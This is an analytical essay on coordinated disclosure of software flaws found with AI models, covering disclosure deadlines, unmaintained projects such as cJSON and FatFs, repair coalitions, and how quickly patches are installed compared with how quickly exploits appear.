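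Project Zero has good practical reasons to ignore severity when setting deadlines. It reports only flaws it considers substantial, and a single deadline avoids arguments over ratings. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers will burn out and give up. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. Those projects had 90 days, so this is good evidence that volunteers can fix a well-documented serious flaw within a month. It doesn't show that they can keep doing so when several companies send them dozens of reports at once. Maintainers had patched only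 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, although many of those were less serious.

Anthropic admits that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or a workaround where possible, and to agree on a pace before it sends many findings to one project. In the model, a usable patch makes the flaw easier to fix, which makes a shorter deadline more reasonable.

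### Early access for chosen partners

A finder can also tell some defenders before everyone else. These defenders are easy to list, unlike the readers of a public advisory. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan. Because the partners were known, critics could argue about who was included and who was left out.

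At first, Anthropic required the partners to keep their findings from Claude Mythos Preview confidential. Suppose a bank in the programme found a flaw in a remote-login product that a small credit union also used. The bank could have switched off the affected feature the same day, but the rule would have stopped it from warning the credit union. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that the rule left smaller organisations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

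Anthropic changed the rule in May 2026. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure norms, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality in the programme's early stages. They may have had good reasons, since a bank wouldn't want outsiders to learn of unfixed flaws in its systems.

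Partners still choose whether to share, so the credit union hears about the flaw only if the bank decides to tell it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes the remaining complaint that 40 to 50 organisations see what the model can find before anyone else does. Their early access can also help others. If Apple finds and fixes a flaw in its phones, everyone who installs the update benefits, but if a bank only protects its own network, other users of the same product gain nothing.

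Landolt and colleagues make a general argument for giving defenders a head start. In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. If a company releases a new AI model to both at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. The defender does better by getting the new model first, while the attacker has to use the previous one.

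The size of that benefit is uncertain because Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what AI models can do. Their model supports giving some defenders early access, but it includes only one defender, who protects everybody, so it can't show whether large banks should get access before credit unions.

Telling more defenders also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking a secret before the fix, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations and 39% with fifty. A small organisation that hears early needs someone who can act on the warning. It may gain more if its supplier is warned early and can fix the product for all customers.

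### Checking later what a finder knew

Outsiders can't observe the secret period while it lasts, but they can use the hashes in Anthropic's ledger to check part of it afterward. Anthropic computes each hash with SHA-3-512, a standard method, from a file that includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal the flaw.

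Before Anthropic reports a finding to the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and its date. After the report, it also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, the ledger also shows the project's name and the type of flaw. Anthropic then publishes the file itself.

Suppose Anthropic publishes the hash of a file describing a flaw on 1 March, reports the flaw to the maintainer on 1 May and publishes the file in June. Anyone who saved a copy of the ledger in March can then prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw at least two months before reporting it. If criminals used the same flaw in April, that delay would matter a great deal to the victims.

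A hash shows only that the finder knew of a flaw by the date the hash was published. Anthropic could have found the flaw weeks earlier. A hash also can't show when a report arrived, which OpenSSL and Anthropic dispute for the signed-email flaw. An outsider would need the message itself to settle that. If Anthropic withdraws a published finding and removes its file, only people who kept a copy can still check the finding.

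Anthropic's ledger covers its own search of open-source software. It doesn't show what Glasswing's partners found in their own products, when they found it or whom they told.

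## What should be done about a flaw in a project nobody maintains?

An unmaintained project is one that people still use although nobody reliably answers reports or releases fixes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, calls a flaw in such a project the hardest case for coordinated disclosure when many suppliers use the code, and expects AI to uncover more such flaws. In July 2026, flaws found with help from AI came to light in two of these projects. One was cJSON, which reads structured data for other programs, and the other was FatFs, which lets small devices read memory cards and USB drives. In both cases the finders published their results although most of the flaws had no official fix.

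### Abandoned, archived, dormant or overloaded?

The owner of an archived project has formally closed it, and GitHub then shows a banner and blocks new reports and changes. An abandoned project's maintainers have left for good, usually without announcing it. A dormant project's maintainers do little for months or years but may come back. An overloaded project has active maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle, as curl's did before their July break.

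An abandoned project needs a new maintainer, but an overloaded maintainer may only need a tested patch and more time. Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable suggests telling the two cases apart by checking how recently the code changed, how often new versions appear, and how quickly anyone responds to security reports (IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*). The response to security reports is probably the best guide, because a small library that nobody has changed for years may be finished rather than abandoned.

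A finder should also check whether fixes reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a search for security fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a released version. Such searches used to be very hard and are now very easy, presumably for attackers too. In mid-2026, libssh2, a library for secure connections, had a fix in its main code but not in any release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* reports that, according to an analyst, attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

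cJSON is probably dormant, though the evidence conflicts. Its change log dates the latest release to 9 September 2025 (cJSON, 2025). By June 2026 the main code contained several security fixes that users of that release didn't have, so Zeckma (2026) bundled them into a patch for people who build their own Linux systems. Yet the researcher who published 33 cJSON flaws in July found that some reports had gone unanswered for years, according to *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON* (Coopersmith, 2026).

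When the signs conflict about whether a project is maintained, the finder can write to the maintainers and ask whether anyone will read a report. She should not hint at where the flaw is. Madhavapeddy (2026), who has handled several recent security reports, says that AI agents can now write exploits from only a rumour of a bug.

### How much unmaintained software is in use?

The best figures on inactive projects cover companies that have their code audited. Synopsys, which sold such audits, reported in 2024 that 49% of the codebases it examined contained a component with no development in the past two years. A codebase may contain hundreds of components and is counted if even one is inactive, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all components are abandoned. Some inactive components may also be finished rather than abandoned.

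The two-year test can also miss projects that need help. cJSON would pass it because it had a release in 2025, but Debian's *Information on source package cjson* lists at least four flaws from 2026 as open in all four Debian versions it covers.

Courtney Miller and colleagues studied npm, the JavaScript registry, and found that even widely used packages were often abandoned, and that many projects that depended on an abandoned package didn't respond. Projects removed an abandoned package faster if its maintainers had announced the end of support.

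Devices are harder to count than codebases. runZero's *Six FatFs bugs, one very large blast radius* names nine platforms that contain FatFs. Manufacturers have used these platforms to build security cameras, drones, industrial controllers and cryptocurrency wallets, and nobody knows how many of those devices are still running.

### Why coordinated disclosure fails

If nobody maintains a project, a disclosure deadline can't pressure anyone to fix a flaw. When the deadline expires, attackers learn about the flaw while it still has no fix.

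Anyone can write a patch, but only the maintainers can accept it and publish a release, so users who install updates automatically don't get the fix. Some of the unanswered cJSON reports already had patches attached. The researcher who found the 33 flaws warns against simply applying these patches, because some add new bugs that no maintainer has caught.

There is also no maintainer to confirm the findings. The security company runZero published seven FatFs flaws, each with a CVE number, and later withdrew one after an outsider, David Brown, pointed out a mistake (NVD's rejected record, *CVE-2026-6685*). An active maintainer might have caught the error before publication. Some of the cJSON flaws cause a crash only in a special test build, so a supplier could spend days on one that does its customers no harm.

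Even an official FatFs fix would not have reached most devices by itself. runZero notes that nearly every manufacturer alters its own copy of the code, so each would have to check that the patch still works in its version.

### What the rules say about silence

Under Anthropic's policy for 2027, if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, the company aims to pass the finding to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps finders and suppliers reach each other. Anthropic then publishes the finding when its normal deadline expires.

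The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. It tries to reach the suppliers whose products contain the flaw, so the process can continue without a maintainer. Its long-standing policy is to publish the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not anyone has a patch.

runZero used CERT/CC's Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC, because the developer of FatFs works in Japan. By the timeline in runZero's *FatFS FAT32 integer overflow in mount_volume()*, the company first wrote to him on 20 April and turned to the coordinator a week later. JPCERT/CC tried three times to reach him in Japanese. On its advice, runZero contacted a major company that uses FatFs on 14 May. The company answered but didn't want the full details. runZero published on 1 July, 72 days after its first message.

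Under Anthropic's new rule, the coordinator would have received the serious FatFs flaws on 5 May, and they would have been published on 20 May, 30 days after the first message. If JPCERT/CC had still taken as long as it did to suggest a company to warn, there would have been no time left to warn that company. So when a maintainer doesn't reply, a finder does better to involve the coordinator after a few days and use the remaining time to reach suppliers.

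The CVE system has a tag, "unsupported-when-assigned", for products that were already out of support when someone requested the CVE number. Readers who see it know they shouldn't wait for a patch. The tag is meant for records in which every affected version is unsupported. That is easy to establish for an archived project, but nobody has declared the end of support for a dormant one like cJSON.

### Silence and private warnings

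If the finder tells nobody, attackers learn nothing from her, but suppliers can't prepare, and anyone who already knows about the flaw keeps the advantage. runZero calls silence about FatFs "almost entirely security theater". In 2017 its researchers examined FatFs by hand and ran automated tests on it for several days without finding anything compelling. In March 2026 the same researchers found the flaws with GitHub Copilot and basic prompts, and they expect others to do the same.

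Privately warning the largest companies that build the code into their products protects many people quickly. It helps those companies' customers most, while a small manufacturer with the same flaw isn't told. The recipients also have to want the information. runZero doesn't explain why the large company declined the details, but a supplier that knows about a flaw may have to spend money on it.

A finder can decide whom to warn by testing which products an attacker could harm. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an AI system called NOVA that searched 3,915 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that, in the package collections it examined, NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses and 4,141 cases where an application's code reached a flawed package. In 2,776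 of those cases, NOVA triggered the flaw from the application itself, so a finder should warn the suppliers of those applications first.

Unit 42 did not name any of the affected projects, and says it is working with maintainers and two of the new repair coalitions. A company that isn't part of this work can't find out whether it uses one of the flawed packages.

### Publishing a workaround, a patch or a fork

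A workaround reduces the danger without changing the flawed code. For example, one FatFs flaw affects only devices that support exFAT, a format for large memory cards, so a manufacturer could turn off that support if its customers don't need it. The owner of a security camera usually can't turn it off, but she can keep strangers away from the card slot, because most attacks on FatFs require a specially prepared card or drive.

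Finders often publish working demonstrations as well. runZero released a complete exploit example and corrupt disk images, which manufacturers can use to test altered copies of FatFs but which also give attackers a starting point. The cJSON write-up contains a demonstration of every flaw but no fix for most, which helps attackers more than a patch would. On the mailing list where Coopersmith posted the findings, Funk (2026) objected that someone who had let AI write part of the article was complaining about presumably unpaid maintainers.

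A finder who publishes a patch saves every supplier from writing one, but each supplier still has to find the patch, judge it and apply it. Someone who starts a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project, also promises to keep releasing fixes. But users have to switch to the fork, and if there are several, choose one without knowing which will last.

A private fork protects only its owner's customers, and even a public one can be hard for others to use. Apple publishes its altered copy of libxml2, a library that reads XML files. A reader of *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) compared Apple's copy with the original and found 448 kilobytes of differences, most of them unexplained. Some looked like security fixes, but a struggling maintainer would have had to work out which ones applied to the current version.

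Somebody can also mark the package as unsafe. Debian's package pages already warn when a program depends on packages that need a new maintainer. Labels like this most help developers who are choosing a library, and the npm study suggests that those already using a library also act faster when it is labelled. Labels don't help households whose routers contain the code.

### libxml2 finds new maintainers

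In May 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, was spending several hours a week on security reports. He announced that he would now make reports public from the start and fix flaws when he had time, instead of working to deadlines. One GNOME developer worried that attackers would use the flaws before anyone fixed them. Wellnhofer replied that Apple, Google and Microsoft made billions with software that included libxml2 and should switch to something better or help improve it. According to Brockmeier, the project had received about $11,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Google.

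Wellnhofer said then that he would gladly train a successor but had no candidates. He announced his resignation in September in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*. Iván Chavero, a volunteer who had already taken over a related library, offered to help in the replies. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reported that the project's page later carried a notice that it was "unmaintained" and that it would be "foolish" to use it on untrusted data.

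Chavero and Daniel Garcia Moreno became libxml2's new maintainers on 9 December, according to Chavero (2025). They removed the word "unmaintained" but still advise against using libxml2 on untrusted data. They accept confidential reports, promise only their best effort, and invite anyone who needs an urgent fix to write it themselves. The project went from overloaded to unmaintained to maintained again in about seven months, so a finder who relied on an old label would not have sent her report to people who were willing to read it.

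### XZ and the danger of handing over control

When a new maintainer takes over a project, users receive new releases through the same channel as before. A transfer is therefore the quickest way to deliver fixes, but also the most dangerous if the new maintainer is dishonest.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, had little time for it. Someone calling himself Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. In 2022 several accounts, probably run by Tan or his accomplices, complained about the slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor that would have let its creators run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The backdoor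 had not yet reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

Tan's good work over two years was part of the attack, so a record of helpful contributions isn't enough to justify giving someone full control. AI agents could make such a record easier to build. It is safer to give the newcomer limited rights and require a second person to approve each release. Users also need a way to compare releases with the public code, because Tan put a key part of the backdoor only in the packaged release files.

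A fork under a new name carries less of this risk because people receive it only if they choose to, but that also means it takes longer to protect them. If attackers are already using the flaw, transferring the project to a known organisation may be worth the risk, but transferring it to an eager stranger is not.

### The repair coalitions of 2026

Between May and July 2026, companies and the US government announced several shared efforts to fix flaws found by AI. The table draws mainly on Infosecurity Magazine's survey of these efforts.

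| Effort | Led by | Who benefits first | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Customers, initially large banks | Two services launched in July |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | Members | Over 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Users of critical open-source projects | Still taking shape in August |
| OSERA | FINOS, a finance industry forum | Financial companies | Established in June |
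| Gold Eagle | US government | Open-source projects and US critical infrastructure companies | Announced in July |

Akrites makes the clearest promise about unmaintained projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) says Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will fix the latest version. Its founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and other organisations can join if they contribute engineers or money. Perron (2026), who directs its response team, says it will check each finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before contacting a project. But a fix to the latest version doesn't help a manufacturer that altered an old copy years ago.

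Some developers feared that Akrites would take over projects whose maintainers were merely slow. Wheeler (2026) answered that it would step in only where there is no active maintainer. cJSON would still be a hard case, since someone released a version last year. Emily Shepherd objected that a licence may allow copies but forbid others to use the project's name, whether or not anyone maintains it. Rainbolt (2026) replied that Akrites could then rename its fork, which would be better than leaving every cJSON user permanently vulnerable. Renaming deals with the legal objection, but users would have to switch to the fork.

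Lightwell's premium service does help with old versions. A customer who has used a powerful AI model to find a flaw submits it, and Red Hat writes a patch for the exact version the customer runs. In August the service was open only to founding partners. A less restricted service, Lightwell Network, supplies ready-made, signed packages. IBM has offered it free to more than 185 universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks, but a small router manufacturer is neither one of these nor a founding partner.

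Athena's members pool their findings, and Chainguard gives members privately repaired versions before the flaws become public. This protects members while everyone else waits for a fix.

It is hard to tell what any of these efforts has fixed. Chainguard's figure of 40,000 counts flaws processed, which could mean little more than sorting them. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run in which Athena confirmed over a dozen flaws in one project, most of which would let an attacker take control without logging in, but that result is about finding flaws rather than fixing them. A list of unmaintained projects that now have a working release would be much better evidence of fixes.

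### An abandoned parser in 400 products

Suppose an AI agent finds a serious flaw in an abandoned parser. The finder can identify 400 products that contain the parser. An unknown number of unidentified devices also contain it, and these count as U more products. The finder wants to leave as few products as possible exposed, meaning vulnerable to an attacker who knows about the flaw.

If she stays silent, nobody fixes the 400 known products or the U unknown ones. If attackers have a chance q of finding the flaw while the products are in use, the expected number exposed is q × (400 + U). Suppose she publishes without a patch and the makers of 80 known products write their own. That leaves 320 + U exposed. Suppose instead she includes a tested patch, and the makers of 280 known products and 10% of the unknown ones apply it. That leaves 120 + 0.9U. A CVE record would also help automated scanners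 detect the parser, and a maintained fork would give manufacturers a source of fixes. If these raise the share of unknown products that get fixed to 30%, 120 + 0.7U remain exposed.

| Action | Exposed if U = 100 | Exposed if U = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, q = 50% | 250 | 700 |
| Silence, q = 90% | 450 | 1,260 |
| Publish without a patch | 420 | 1,320 |
| Publish with a patch | 210 | 1,020 |
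| Patch, CVE record and fork | 190 | 820 |

The patch makes a large difference. With no unknown products, publishing without a patch is better than silence only if attackers have more than an 80% chance of finding the flaw. With a patch, the threshold is 30%. With 1,000 unknown products, even the full package is better than silence only if that chance is above about 59%.

The evidence on q is mixed. Only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings matched anything in the public record, which suggests that most such flaws don't surface quickly elsewhere. But that check covered a short period and couldn't detect flaws that attackers had found or other researchers had reported privately. Devices may stay in use for ten years while AI models improve, so for a flaw that an ordinary agent found, 90% seems a more realistic value of q than 50%.

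She should therefore contact a coordinator within days and have someone else test the patch. Then she could warn the largest manufacturers about a month before publishing. If they fix 90 products, 310 of the 400 known products will still be open to attack when she publishes. But if she tells 20 companies and each has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is about 18%, so she needs the patch ready before she warns anyone.

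After the month, she should publish the patch and the CVE record, and ask Akrites or another established organisation to run the fork. Publishing would increase the risk for some owners. If 1,000 unknown products contain the parser, the chance that attackers know about the flaw would rise from 90% to 100% for the owners of 700 of them. They could protect themselves by disconnecting their devices, but most will never learn that the devices contain the parser.

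## Once a fix is public, do defenders install it before attackers use it?

A patch fixes a flaw on the systems that install it, but it also shows attackers where to find the flaw on systems that haven't. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming available and users installing it the patch gap. AI models can now turn some patches into working exploits within hours, while companies often take more than a month to install a patch. Attackers could therefore very often exploit a flaw before companies fix it, but they seem to ignore most flaws. Most of the flaws they do use have been public for over a month before anyone sees an attack.

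### From patch to exploit

Working out an exploit from a patch used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020.

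Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. They chose 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of them (44%), the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The researchers also chose 21 patches to the core of Windows, which is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The model wrote exploits for eight of those (38%). These eight cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

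Anthropic's public models did worse, even with their safeguards switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows. But the models are improving quickly at the earlier step of making the program crash at the flaw. Opus 4.5 could do that for 2 of the 18 Firefox patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14.

A real attack would be harder than the test. The researchers ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's figures therefore measure how much faster one difficult step has become, not how long a whole attack takes.

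With open-source software, attackers can study a fix before defenders can install it. Firefox's developers add fixes to the public code before releasing the version that contains them. For the flaws in the test, the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have finished its first exploit about 18 days before users could install the fix. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases, which shortens the wait.

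Keeping the strongest models from the public may not help for long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026).

### How many flaws attackers use

Publishing a flaw attracted attackers long before AI could write exploits. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined records of files downloaded on 11 million computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. So secrecy had kept most attackers, though not all, from using these flaws.

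Recent counts of flaws under attack vary widely. For the first half of 2026, the US agency CISA has 82 flaws in its catalogue, while the security company Flashpoint counted 239 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. VulnCheck counted 495, as Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. CISA requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw. VulnCheck gathers evidence from dozens of organisations, and a third of the flaws it counted are in website-management software, especially WordPress add-ons. It saw attackers use 61 of the 495 against its own decoy computers, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

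Even the largest count of attacked flaws is small compared with the number of flaws published. VulnCheck recorded 1.4 newly attacked flaws for every 100 new CVE records, down from 2.7 in late 2023. New CVE records rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly attacked flaws rose by only 10%. Attacks may still catch up, since attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw years after its publication.

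Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which he compares with 1.4% for all flaws. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% is attacks on flaws of any age divided by the number of new records. But it gives no sign that attackers have especially targeted AI's published findings.

### Why estimates of attackers' speed differ

VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's CVE record to the first known attack in the first half of 2026. Rapid7, another security company, reports an average of three days for the third quarter, with 71% of attacks starting within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Rapid7's figure covers 43 serious flaws, while VulnCheck's covers every flaw it first saw under attack in the first half of the year, even if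 the flaw had been public for a decade.

Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website run by a security researcher, which includes only flaws with known attacks. If it groups them by year of disclosure, as its charts suggest, the latest year will always look fast, because a flaw from early 2026 can only be in the data if somebody attacked it within months, while those from 2021 have had five years to attract a late attack.

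Mandiant estimates that attacks in 2025 began an average of seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after it. But the average can fall before the patch even if most attacks come after it. Suppose attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs. The average is then about seven days before the patch, although defenders who installed the nine other patches within two days would have been in time for those flaws.

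This table shows the full spread of VulnCheck's times, which is more informative than any average. The counts come from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026).

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before or on the day of the CVE record | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to 2 years after | 36% | 43% |
| More than 2 years after | 26% | 19% |

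Among flaws that attackers used, the share first attacked within a month of becoming public hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known attack fell from 120 days to 80, largely because attackers took up fewer very old flaws. An organisation that patched everything within a month would have fixed the other 61% of the 2026 flaws before the first known attack, though some earlier attacks probably went unnoticed.

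The first row also overstates how many attacks came before any public warning. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that in some cases attackers had used a supplier's published advisory before anyone published a CVE record (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

An advisory can give attackers enough information to exploit a flaw. In March 2026, attackers targeted a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its advisory appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. No public exploit existed at the time. The security company Sysdig, which recorded the attacks, says the attackers worked from the advisory's description, but doesn't say that they used AI.

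AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked. Exploits of any kind started 32% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, so faster patching alone would not have saved most victims. Many attackers instead used deceptive phone calls or access that someone else had already gained.

### How fast users install fixes

Browsers are among the quickest programs to update. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers in stages, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Even this schedule is slow compared with the hours Mythos Preview needed.

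Company networks take much longer. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which they have the most reason to fix. They fully fixed 26% in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. Even the best performers fixed only 30–40% of these flaws in the first week, according to The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026).

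Using data from the security company Bitsight, the credit-rating company Moody's reports a median of 87 days for flaws under attack and 107 for others. Half the flaws under attack were therefore still open after almost three months. Verizon's 43 days presumably covers only completed fixes, since organisations left about three in four flaws at least partly open. That would explain much of the difference.

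Part of the delay comes from the number of flaws organisations have to fix. The median organisation had 16 from CISA's catalogue in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

Industrial controllers, medical equipment and household devices often take even longer to patch. Their owners may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period, or for the manufacturer to adapt the fix. As with FatFs, some manufacturers may never do so.

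### What an earlier exploit changes

Suppose that half of the systems still without a patch install it every 30 days. The share that remains unpatched after t days is:

U = 0.5^(t/30)

If an exploit arrives on day 30, 50% of systems are still unpatched, compared with 98% if it arrives on day 1. Even if defenders speed up and patch half of the remaining systems every seven days, 91% are still unpatched on day 1. Faster patching might therefore no longer seem to matter much.

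But attackers can't break into every system at once. Suppose that once attacks begin, each unpatched system has a 1% chance of being broken into each day. At the slower pace, it also has about a 2.3% chance of being patched each day. Attackers therefore break into about 30% of the systems that were unpatched when attacks began, since 1 / (1 + 2.3) is about 0.30. The rest are patched first. At the faster pace, the daily chance of a patch is 9.9%, and attackers break into about 9%.

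| | Half patch every 30 days | Half patch every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched on day 1 | 98% | 91% |
| Unpatched on day 30 | 50% | 5% |
| Broken into if attacks start on day 1 | 30% | 8% |
| Broken into if attacks start on day 30 | 15% | 0.5% |

When defenders patch at the slower pace, an exploit that arrives on day 1 instead of day 30 doubles the number of victims. Faster patching more than offsets this increase, with attackers breaking into only 8% of systems, compared with 15% when both sides were slow. But if attackers could reach every unpatched system on the first day, they would still break into 91% of systems, even with faster patching.

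The example also assumes that every system eventually gets the patch. If a fifth never do, attackers can keep exploiting those systems for years.

### PHP2Shell: millions of unpatched servers

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released patches for two flaws that researchers call PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server. Researchers at the security company Wiz told Help Net Security that the flaws had been there for decades, but that writing an exploit was close to the limit of what people could do until AI models made it easier (*PHP2Shell*, 2026).

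Amazon's decoy computers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

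Administrators installed the fix quickly at first. The security company Censys, which scans the internet, saw about 4.3 million PHP services a day switch to a fixed version on 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October the pace had fallen to under 350,000 a day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Of the 42.3 million vulnerable services that Censys had seen by then, 23% had switched. Four days later the share was about 29%, judging by the totals in Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

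In the example with a 30-day pace, only 11% of systems would have the patch after five days and 19% after nine. PHP's users patched faster than that at first, but many who haven't patched have no easy way to do so. About 24 million services run PHP 8.1 or older, for which there is no official new release. Censys can't see the version on more than half of all PHP services, and the version number is misleading for some of the rest.

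Two weeks after the patch, investigators had confirmed few break-ins, although some 30 million services appeared vulnerable. The main case involved 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and one management server, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. An exploit for one server rarely works on another because it depends on the server's setup. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had targeted only 240 of about 19,000 devices, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

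This obstacle may not last. Hacktron, a security company, reports that the strongest AI models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Careful intruders may also have broken in unnoticed. Still, PHP2Shell shows that the number of unpatched systems is a poor estimate of the number of victims.

### Who falls behind

Small organisations often depend on somebody else's update. PHP's security team published source-code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but users still have to build PHP from that code or get it from a supplier. The project offers no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026). A charity whose website runs on one of those older versions may have to pay someone to rewrite parts of the site before it can upgrade.

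Such a charity may have felt safe because it had little worth stealing. Moody's expects AI to make smaller companies more attractive targets by lowering the cost of an attack. Attackers can also reuse an exploit, so one that costs $2,000 and works unchanged on 1,000 small websites costs $2 per site. If the exploit needs several hours of adaptation for each site, as with PHP2Shell, most small sites remain poor targets until that work becomes cheap too.

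A hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to fix a scanner, and it can't restart equipment while patients are using it. Other owners don't know they have anything to patch. For example, the firewalls in the PHP2Shell attacks had management pages that run on PHP, which few people would expect.

Large organisations fall behind on patching too. Moody's considers those with big networks and weak patching particularly exposed, because a big network has more places to attack. But large organisations are more likely than small ones to have staff who can find the vulnerable systems and decide which to fix first.

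### What helps without a patch

A third party can block an attack before it reaches the flawed software. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, rules that filter out the known PHP2Shell attacks. This protected small websites even if their owners had never heard of the flaws, although a new form of the attack might get past the rules.

An owner can also make a system harder to reach. Palo Alto Networks told customers to take their firewalls' management pages off the public internet and allow only trusted internal addresses to connect. PHP's developers listed settings that reduce the risk without removing it.

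If nothing else works, the owner can switch the system off. CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both recommended this for PHP servers that couldn't get the patch, and Cybernews reports that Wikipedia and the Internet Archive temporarily shut down services. Switching off a hobby website does little harm, but a hospital that switches off its appointment system harms its patients.

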